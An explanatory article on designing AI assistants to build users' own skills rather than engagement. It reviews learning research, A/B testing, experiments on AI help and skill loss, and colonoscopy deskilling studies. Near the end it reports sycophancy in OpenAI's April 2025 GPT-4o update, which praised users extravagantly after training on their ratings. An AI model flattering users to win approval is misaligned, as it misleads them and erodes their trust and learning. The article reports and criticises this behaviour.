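# Designing AI products for human learning rather than engagement or productivity

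## What does it mean to design an AI product for its users' growth?

Designing an AI product for its users' growth means aiming to leave people more capable on their own than they were before they used it. Most software teams aim instead to keep people coming back or to help them finish their work sooner. Designing for growth draws on product management for the metrics and experiments that teams use to decide how to change their software. It also draws on the psychology of learning, where experiments going back to the 1920s indicate that how well people do while practising is a poor guide to how much they have learned.

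Suppose a junior programmer has written a Python function that adds up a shop's orders for the month, and the totals come out slightly low. The function loops over `range(1, days)`, which in Python stops one short of `days`, so it never counts the last day of the month. The programmer pastes the code into an AI assistant and asks it to fix the bug.

If the team behind the assistant wants more use, a good response corrects the line and keeps the conversation going by offering to check the rest of the file, write some tests or explain how Python's loops work. If the team wants faster completion, a good response corrects the line, quickly runs the tests and ends there. If the team wants the programmer to become more capable, the assistant might ask which day the loop reaches last and let the programmer find the line, giving a stronger hint if needed and the fix if that hint fails too. Fixing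 the bug then takes five minutes instead of twenty seconds, but the team hopes the programmer will spot the next error of this kind sooner, in different code and without the assistant.

### Three kinds of target

Engagement is how often and how long people use a product. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on what AI systems optimise, lists the usual measures for social media: time on the platform, clicks, shares, comments, return visits and session length. For a chat assistant, the measures would be messages, minutes and days of use. An engagement objective makes one of these numbers the target. User retention, the share of users who come back, is also an engagement measure, even when a team describes it as long-term value. Recommender systems, for example, pick what people see next in a feed. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), most attempts to optimise them for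 long-term value still measure that value as retention or sustained engagement.

A growth objective is a target for what users become able to do, such as the share of unfamiliar bugs they can find without help a month later. A productivity objective instead targets users' output per unit of time while they have the AI, such as the number of bugs they close per hour.

The word "growth" is ambiguous. In most software companies it means growth in the number of users, and a "growth team" works on sign-ups and return visits. *Architectural Wisdom* uses "growth objective" to mean the platform's own expansion. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, comes closer to the sense that matters for learning. It proposes tracking changes in people's autonomy, mastery of skills and resilience, and asks whether an AI agent serves as a scaffold or a crutch. Skill is the easiest of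 the three to test, and a growth objective can be limited to skill.

These targets don't always conflict. A programmer who learns from an assistant may well come back to it, and will probably work faster next month. A growth objective also doesn't always favour giving a hint over fixing the code. Someone who has corrected a hundred loops of this kind gains nothing from being asked about another, and a junior programmer who is trying to learn database design may learn more if the assistant fixes the loop. So a team has to specify which ability it wants to raise, and in whom, before it can define a good response.

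The team also learns very little from a single response. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe a mentor who walks a student through one coding problem after another and eventually sees that the student is learning to rely on the mentor instead of learning to code. Each answer was good, but the sequence of answers caused the problem. This matters for AI products because AI help can make people perform worse later when they work without it.

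### Doing well in practice and learning something

Two measurements recur throughout research on AI and learning. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI at hand. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does a similar task after the AI is gone. The gap between them is a new case of an older distinction, which Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, set out in a review of several decades of experiments. Performance, in their usage, is what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and it fluctuates. Learning is a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour, one that lasts and that carries over to new situations. The carrying over is called transfer, and Pan and Bjork (2020) describe it as applying a skill wherever it is relevant, beyond tasks that match the training. (Psychologists call the lasting part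 "retention". "Delayed recall" is a safer name for memory of learned material in a discussion that also has to deal with user retention.)

How well people perform during practice and how much they retain can move in opposite directions. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group finished all the problems on one shape before starting the next, while another group worked on the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more a week later. In a study of word lists, people who had read a list repeatedly recalled 50% of it after five minutes, while people who had spent the time testing themselves recalled 28%. Two days later, the self-testers recalled slightly more, at 25% compared with 23%.

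An experiment from 1968 comes closest to the case of a helpful AI assistant. Participants learned to follow a moving target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements and some without. The guided group did better in training and in the first tests afterwards. After six weeks, the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Guiding someone's hand is very different from correcting their code, so the parallel is only suggestive. But the experiment shows that help can improve performance during training and soon afterwards without improving long-term retention.

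People can also learn without showing it in their performance. In a 1930 maze study, rats that got no food at the goal showed little sign of knowing the way for the first ten days. When researchers put food there on the eleventh day, the rats' errors fell almost immediately to the level of rats that had been fed all along. A product team that measured only daily performance would have missed the learning in those first ten days.

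Measuring users' growth therefore requires testing them without the AI, but that isn't quite enough. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, scores well, and later can neither remember nor apply the material. A programmer who fixes a second loop two minutes after seeing the first one corrected is in the same position. The stronger test is whether users can do a task that looks different after a delay.

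### Difficulties worth keeping

If easy practice can mislead, some difficulty must be useful. In 1994, Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulty" for an obstacle that slows people down in practice but improves what they retain. *Introducing desirable difficulties into practice and instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) lists the main ones: varying the conditions of practice, interleaving separate topics, spacing sessions out, and teaching through tests instead of presenting the material again. For the junior programmer, a spaced test might be to find a similar bug planted in other code ten days later.

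*Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) describes every memory as having two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, which depends on how many connections it has to related knowledge. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind right now. Recalling or restudying an item raises its storage strength, but the gain is smaller when its retrieval strength is already high. Rereading an explanation after one minute adds little storage strength because the explanation is still fresh, while recalling it after a week takes effort and adds more. On this account, a little forgetting helps learning, so an assistant that instantly supplies what the user has half forgotten may remove the most useful moment of practice.

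The Bjorks point out that many difficulties are not desirable, and that even a desirable one becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the background to overcome it. A slow interface or a cryptic error message teaches nobody anything. A question about the loop's last value helps a programmer who knows roughly how loops work, but only frustrates one who doesn't. The Bjorks also admit they were naive to think that people would adopt these methods once they saw the evidence. Learners perform worse at first and benefit only later, so those who judge a method by how practice is going tend to prefer the worse one.

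### Scaffolding, fading and offloading

The usual way to keep difficulty within reach is scaffolding, temporary support that lets a learner do a task slightly beyond what they could do alone. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) traces the term to a 1976 study of a tutor helping small children build a wooden pyramid. Withdrawing the support as the learner improves later became known as "fading". For example, a swimming teacher scaffolds by holding a child up with two hands, and fades that support by switching to one hand and then letting go.

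Pea treats fading, the gradual removal of support, as part of the definition of scaffolding. If the support is never removed, he calls the activity distributed intelligence, meaning that the person and the tool accomplish it together. He notes that for much computer-based work, nobody expects the person to manage without the tool. That may be a sensible arrangement, but it makes for a different product from one that teaches, and a team should know which it is building.

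Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, give the same coding request to three AI tutor designs. The first answers and builds whatever the learner asks for. The second only ever asks questions. The third starts by asking, adds help each time the learner fails to use what it has offered, and reduces help as soon as the learner does use it. Only the third has the features that, in their view, distinguish scaffolding from help in general: it adjusts to what the learner has shown, it fades, and it hands responsibility over to the learner. Knowing when to withdraw help is hard for any teacher. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) argues that it is also hard for generative AI, because its back-and-forth gives constant implicit support, with no obvious point at which to remove it.

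The simplest version of scaffolding, in which tutors give more help after failure and less after success, has weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A 1978 experiment with 32 children in four groups reported very large benefits from this rule. In 2025 Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues published a preregistered replication, *What it takes to tutor*, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. According to Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, it had 285 children, and those whose tutors followed the rule were later no better at solving the puzzle alone than children who had simply watched a demonstration or followed spoken instructions. Smit suspects that three-year-olds' wandering attention contributed to the result. The replication is evidence against applying the rule mechanically in a short session with very young children. It is much weaker evidence about withdrawing help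 from an adult over weeks, but designers of AI tutors should not assume that the rule works because textbooks repeat it.

From the learner's side, this exchange is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental step to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Whether that does harm depends on whether the person wanted to be able to do the step themselves. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review of the psychology, gives the example of setting a phone to remind you of an appointment. Few people mind getting worse at remembering appointments. But a junior programmer who asks an assistant why the totals are low hands over the diagnosis, which is the skill they need to practise.

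### How a team steers a product

Software teams usually settle such questions with A/B tests rather than by argument. A computer randomly assigns users to two versions of a product, and the team compares the results. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so if the results differ by more than chance would explain, the version is probably the cause.

The team chooses in advance a primary metric, which it tries to raise, and usually some guardrail metrics, which it must not let fall. At Microsoft, the primary metric is called the "overall evaluation criterion", and a product ideally has just one, according to a summary by the blogger acolyer (2017) in *A dirty dozen*. When several outcomes matter, a team can combine them into a single score, for instance by adding gains in ability and subtracting a penalty for lost time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple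 metrics* (2024) warns that designing such a score generally takes prolonged research and strong agreement within the organisation.

A team can use the same metrics to pursue any of the three targets, depending on which metric it makes primary and which it treats as guardrails. An engagement team might make weekly visits its primary metric and use the share of correct fixes as a guardrail. A growth team could make unaided debugging its primary metric, with guardrails to keep fixes from taking too long and weekly visits from falling too low, since users can't learn from an assistant they have stopped using.

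Users' growth is hard to measure in time to guide product decisions. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* that a usable metric must be measurable within the span of the experiment, computable, and sensitive and timely enough to guide a decision. Visits and minutes of use easily meet those conditions because the product's logs record them. What a programmer will be able to do alone next month fails at least two of them, and measuring it requires a test.

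In AI products, user feedback can also change the model itself. Users press a thumbs-up button or choose the better of two answers. The developer commonly trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Users usually make these judgements seconds after seeing the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for assistants optimised for well-being, says such short-term signals have helped make assistants fluent and usable, but also push them towards answers that please in the moment. The programmer who receives the corrected line has good reason to press the button, but can't yet know how much they would have learned from the hint.

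### Reading the size of an effect

Studies of learning use different tests, so researchers put their results on a common scale. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose programmers who used a coaching version of the assistant average 66 out of 100 on an unaided debugging test, and those who used the ordinary version average 60. If the SD is 20 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 SD. Averages of 7.2 and 6.6 on a ten-point test with an SD of 2 give the same effect. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the ordinary group to about its 62nd percentile.

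The size of an effect in SDs depends partly on who took the test. If the first test were given to programmers of very similar skill, whose scores had an SD of 10, the same six points would be 0.6 SD. Small effects also take larger groups to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a study has a good chance of detecting an effect if the number of people in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect, which is roughly 180 people for 0.3 SD and 1,600 for 0.1 SD.

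Some people also never use the tools they are offered. Suppose a team offers a coaching tutor to a random 100 of 200 programmers. Forty use it and gain 10 points each, while the other sixty never open it and gain nothing. The average gain across everyone offered the tutor is 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered a tool whether or not one uses it. It understates the gain among those who used the tutor, but comparing only those forty with the group that had no offer would be worse, because people who choose to open a tutor may be keener than the rest and might have scored higher anyway. If the offer does nothing for those who ignore it, dividing the 4 points by the 40% who used the tutor gives their average gain of 10 points.

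## What happens to people's own ability when AI does the task?

People who practise a task with an AI that will do it for them tend to score lower when later tested alone than people who practised without it. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments in which researchers have people work through a set of problems, give only some of them an AI, then test everyone without it. The effects range from large to barely detectable. The experiments mostly measure what people failed to learn in about an hour, rather than the loss of skills they already had.

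### Scores once the AI is gone

The largest trial took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

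The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had an unrestricted chatbot, which usually gave the solution to anyone who asked. The third had a coaching tutor, an AI set up to give hints and ask questions but withhold the finished answer. In the earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students with textbooks averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam. Students with the unrestricted chatbot averaged about 42 in practice and 27 on the exam, and those with the coaching tutor averaged about 65 and 32.

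The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. The coaching tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores unchanged. Students with the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the coaching tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't.

Programmers learning a tool on the job are closer to the case of the junior programmer with the faulty loop. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. All 52 then took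 a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. By the usual rule of thumb, a study needs about 29 people per group for a good chance of detecting an effect that large, and this one had 26. Small studies that detect an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true gap may well be smaller.

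The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either. Some developers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it, which used up the time they gained on the coding. It did help people finish. Four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with it completed both. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group had been clearly faster, because those without AI kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. After Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, the AI group was no longer clearly faster, but the group without AI still learned more.

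The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Developers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with it, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. One common mistake was calling a Trio function without telling Python to wait for its result. Shen and Tamkin think working through such errors taught people to find them. That fits the research on desirable difficulties, although the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to the assistant.

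### Skipped problems, and a biased first result

Liu and colleagues ran three similar experiments online with 1,222 American adults, and also measured how often people gave up. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of lower persistence.

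On those last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the way the researchers screened participants biased this comparison against the AI group. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right. This removed the weakest people from the control group, but someone in the AI group who couldn't add two fractions could still pass by copying three answers. Together with the attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people (26%) from the control group and 6 of 191 (3%) from the AI group. The AI group therefore kept the kind of weak participants who were removed from the control group, and it would have scored lower even if using the AI had no effect on anyone.

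Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 new people. This time everyone tried three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. Because the screening came first, it removed similar shares of both groups, about 12% and 13%. The control group also got a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, so that both groups had something taken away before the test. The gap in the share of problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the effect from 0.45 to 0.20 SD.

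| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Difference | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% | 1% |

The best estimate of the effect in fractions is 0.20 SD. The result held when the researchers kept only people who had solved all three pretest problems. Those who had AI beforehand solved 78% of the test problems, compared with 85% for those who did not. The effect in the reading experiment looks twice as large, but that experiment was much smaller, and its result is compatible with an effect anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 SD.

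The evidence on persistence is weaker than the evidence on scores. The first fractions experiment has the screening problem. In the repeat, the largest of the three experiments, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Only the reading experiment gives a clean, statistically significant result, and the AI group's 8% skip rate there amounts to about 20 skipped problems. The researchers also counted any answer made in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the text that quickly.

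Still, skipping affects the scores, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In both fractions experiments, skips make up about half of the gap between the groups, so perhaps half of what looks like lower ability could be lower willingness to try. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might be less willing. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out that they could have solved it. The experiments tested neither explanation. A simpler possibility is that people on a fixed fee are just annoyed when a convenient tool disappears.

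### Asking for answers and asking for help

People used the AI in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers and identified six patterns of use among those who had the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
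| Asked it again and again to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Developers in both the fastest group and the highest-scoring group had the AI write their code, but those in the highest-scoring group then asked how it worked. The extra effort of typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made little difference to scores. Developers who constantly debugged with the assistant took the longest and learned the least.

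This table is a weak basis for advice because the developers chose their own patterns, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The 86% also comes from only two people. The 12 people in the three high-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, almost the same as the 67% average for the whole group without AI. If those 12 were better learners than most, they might have scored even higher without the assistant.

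After the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. But the people who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%, against 77% in the control group. Both had worked without help, so the AI can't explain the 12-point difference. People who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more determined. The pretest found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems. The same self-selection could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

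The Turkish trial avoids this difficulty, because the researchers decided which students got the coaching tutor. But the coaching tutor's instructions did more than tell it to withhold the solution. They also contained the correct solution and a teacher-written list of common mistakes. The unrestricted chatbot had neither, and when Bastani and colleagues tested it on the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Students who used it might therefore have done badly on the exam because it had taught them wrong methods.

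The simplest explanation for the students' poor exam results is that they had been copying the chatbot's answers during practice. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" If the chatbot's faulty reasoning had misled them, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it reasoned wrongly, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign of this. The chatbot's arithmetic slips also hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, though students who were following the steps should have caught more of the slips. If students were copying, a more accurate chatbot would have raised their practice scores further without improving their exam scores. The coaching tutor's refusal to give solutions is therefore the more likely reason that its users did no worse on the exam than students with textbooks. They did no better either, and improvement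 over textbooks is the harder standard used in later trials of tutoring products.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate how often people ask for help from how much thinking they do first. In their experiment, 124 adults solved puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Help came from a simulated "AI" that was never wrong. Pressing a button revealed the correct position of one object, picked at random. Each solved puzzle earned a point, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to lose 0.1 points per request, lose 0.18 points per request, or have no help available.

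Every group got faster at placing objects correctly. Between the first and last phases, the group without AI gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, the group with expensive help gained 1.66, and the group with cheap help gained 1.32. This order is consistent with cheap help weakening learning, but the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups was not statistically significant. By the end, all three groups were equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed, with the cheap-help group taking about 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-AI group taking 92.

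To look at thinking time, Wu and colleagues calculated each person's "solo share", the fraction of the time on a puzzle that passed before the first request for help. Suppose two people each ask twice during a two-minute puzzle, one immediately and the other after 90 seconds. They have made the same number of requests, but their solo shares are 0% and 75%. The researchers then estimated each person's underlying ability before and after from accuracy and speed together, and modelled the change as

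change in ability = *a* + *b* × starting ability + *c* × solo share.

Here *c* is the part of the improvement associated with thinking alone, among people who started at the same level. It was 0.125 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solving in the final phase. Replacing solo share with the number of requests gave a coefficient of almost exactly zero (interval −0.122 to 0.124).

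Solo share also predicted the final scores of people left out of the fitting slightly better than the number of requests did. This is only modest evidence that independent reasoning matters more than how often someone asks, because the interval for solo share barely excludes zero and the two intervals overlap a good deal. People also chose when to ask, so someone who likes puzzles may both wait longer before asking and improve faster. The finding is more credible because the developers and the fraction solvers show a similar pattern, in which those who used the AI after or alongside their own thinking did better later than those who used it instead.

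### Missed practice or lost skill?

None of these experiments shows people losing a skill. The developers didn't know Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. The puzzle solvers improved on average, even in the group that could get help easily. And ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made adults forget the fractions they learned at school. The groups with AI did worse than people who spent the same time practising without it, probably because they had less practice and perhaps less motivation.

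A student who copies the answers every week for a year will end up well behind one who doesn't, if the effect of each week's missed practice lasts and nothing else makes up for it. The experiments don't show that either condition holds. The fractions and reading sessions took about 15 minutes, and the programming and puzzle studies about an hour. The Turkish trial covered about 15% of the term's mathematics curriculum, but each exam came straight after the practice it tested, so students didn't have to remember the material even until the next day.

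The older research on practice shows that a test given so soon after the task can mislead in either direction. The gap between the groups might widen over the following month because developers who worked out Trio for themselves remember it better. It might also close because neither group uses Trio again and both forget nearly everything.

Many participants also had little reason to learn. Liu and colleagues told people that their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could. On those terms, it made sense to let the AI do the work, and Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that people who needed the library for their jobs would have had a stronger incentive to learn it. The puzzle solvers earned money for every puzzle, slightly more in the final phase, and had to pay for help. The evidence of harm is weakest in that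 study, but the study differs from the others in too many ways to say that incentives were the reason.

The Turkish students are the best evidence that the results aren't just a product of indifferent volunteers. They were in their own school, studying their own curriculum for grades, and those with the unrestricted chatbot still did worse. But their marks on the practice problems also counted, so copying an answer helped them immediately. Many workplaces create the same incentive by rewarding people for finished tasks.

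The results also depend on the comparison group, which in each experiment attempted the same problems without AI. Outside a laboratory, people without AI may ask a colleague or never attempt the task. A programmer who would otherwise have avoided Trio could learn something even from delegating most of the work. Some workplace studies have found that people did better unaided after a period of using AI.

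### Experienced doctors before and after AI

Researchers need to follow experts for months to find out whether AI erodes existing skills. The best-known attempt comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

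Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

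This study is observational, meaning the researchers didn't decide at random which doctors would be exposed to AI. It can show that detection fell, by how much and when, and whether recorded differences explain the fall. The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. The study can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that winter, because it has no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI in the same months.

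Causes other than AI may have contributed to the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find. The reason for referral was missing for 37% of patients, so the researchers could only partly adjust for changes in the mix of patients. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The clinic with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, and Budzyń and colleagues note that an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

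Examinations done with the AI on had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, although randomised trials have found that these systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have overstated the benefit by comparing AI with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened. But detection could also have fallen, with the AI on or off, because that winter's patients had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes in patients, season and trends over time as possible explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against blaming AI alone.

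A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was no better than the first. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but neither group was measurably better or worse after it was removed.

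The Norwegian study is larger and follows doctors for longer, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. Neither study was randomised, and in the Norwegian study every doctor went through the phases in the same order. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also presents the evidence as reassuring.

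The two groups of doctors also differed in their access to AI. The doctors in Norway had lost it permanently by the final phase, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular AI support leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention, much as some of the fraction solvers skipped problems they could have done. A detection rate can't distinguish lost skill from reduced attention, though reduced attention should be easier to correct.

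## Why do engagement targets and user ratings miss learning?

Return visits and thumbs-up ratings show whether people like a product enough to keep using it, but people can like an assistant a great deal and learn nothing from it. A team that uses these numbers to choose between versions of a product will favour whatever raises them, without seeing what happens to users' ability.

### How a stand-in replaces the goal

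Suppose the team behind the junior programmer's assistant wants its users to get better at programming. It can't test them every week, so it uses its logs to track the share of users who come back the next day. That seems reasonable, since people tend to return to things that help them. The team then builds one version that corrects the faulty loop at once and another that asks the user which day the loop reaches last, and gives each to a random half of its users. More people return to the version that corrects the loop, so the team ships it and builds next month's versions on top of it, though nobody decided against learning.

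How much this costs depends on whether the versions that bring people back are also the versions that teach. Suppose the team tests ten versions, and their effects on return visits follow a bell curve. The best of the ten will typically lie about 1.5 SD above the average version (the spread here is between versions, not between people). If *r* is the correlation between a version's effect on return visits and its effect on learning, and learning effects follow a bell curve too, then

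expected learning advantage of the winner = *r* × 1.5 SD.

If the correlation between return visits and learning is 0.5, the winner teaches 0.75 SD better than the average version, and if it is zero, the winner teaches no better than average. If the correlation is −0.3, the winner teaches 0.45 SD worse than average, and testing more versions increases the loss. The best of a hundred would be about 2.5 SD above average on return visits and 0.75 SD below average on learning.

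A team that never tests what its users can do without help can't tell whether engagement with its product is positively or negatively correlated with learning. The correlation may also change over time. Early on, fixing crashes and wrong answers probably helps both return visits and learning. Once those improvements run out, the remaining ways to bring people back may include flattering them and giving them finished answers.

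### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a metric prevailing in this way involves flattery. In spring 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, reconstructs what happened from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions, picked the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

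OpenAI also had a Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and tried out new versions by hand. One member said the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, AI researchers' term for the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

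OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about a day.

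OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model probably became sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, called "reward signals", and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

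Users' approval therefore influenced both HH's training and its A/B test, which measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The test was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people, because pleasing people raised the model's score.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some said the model felt slightly off. The employees' description of the Slack channel suggests that at least some staff had named the problem. In both accounts, staff had doubts and the good numbers outweighed them. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and said that in future it would block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

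Withdrawing HH didn't fully solve the problem either, because OpenAI went back to GG, a late March update that was one of those its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

This case shows that a company can follow a metric over the objections that experienced staff raise before a launch. It can't show that chasing return visits reduces learning, because nobody measured what HH's users learned. Users noticed the flattery within hours, but they are much less likely to notice that they aren't learning. In the Turkish trial, students who practised with the unrestricted chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less.

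### Time spent and daily users

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that it had worked. The company would still track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". It said it was also working to measure long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

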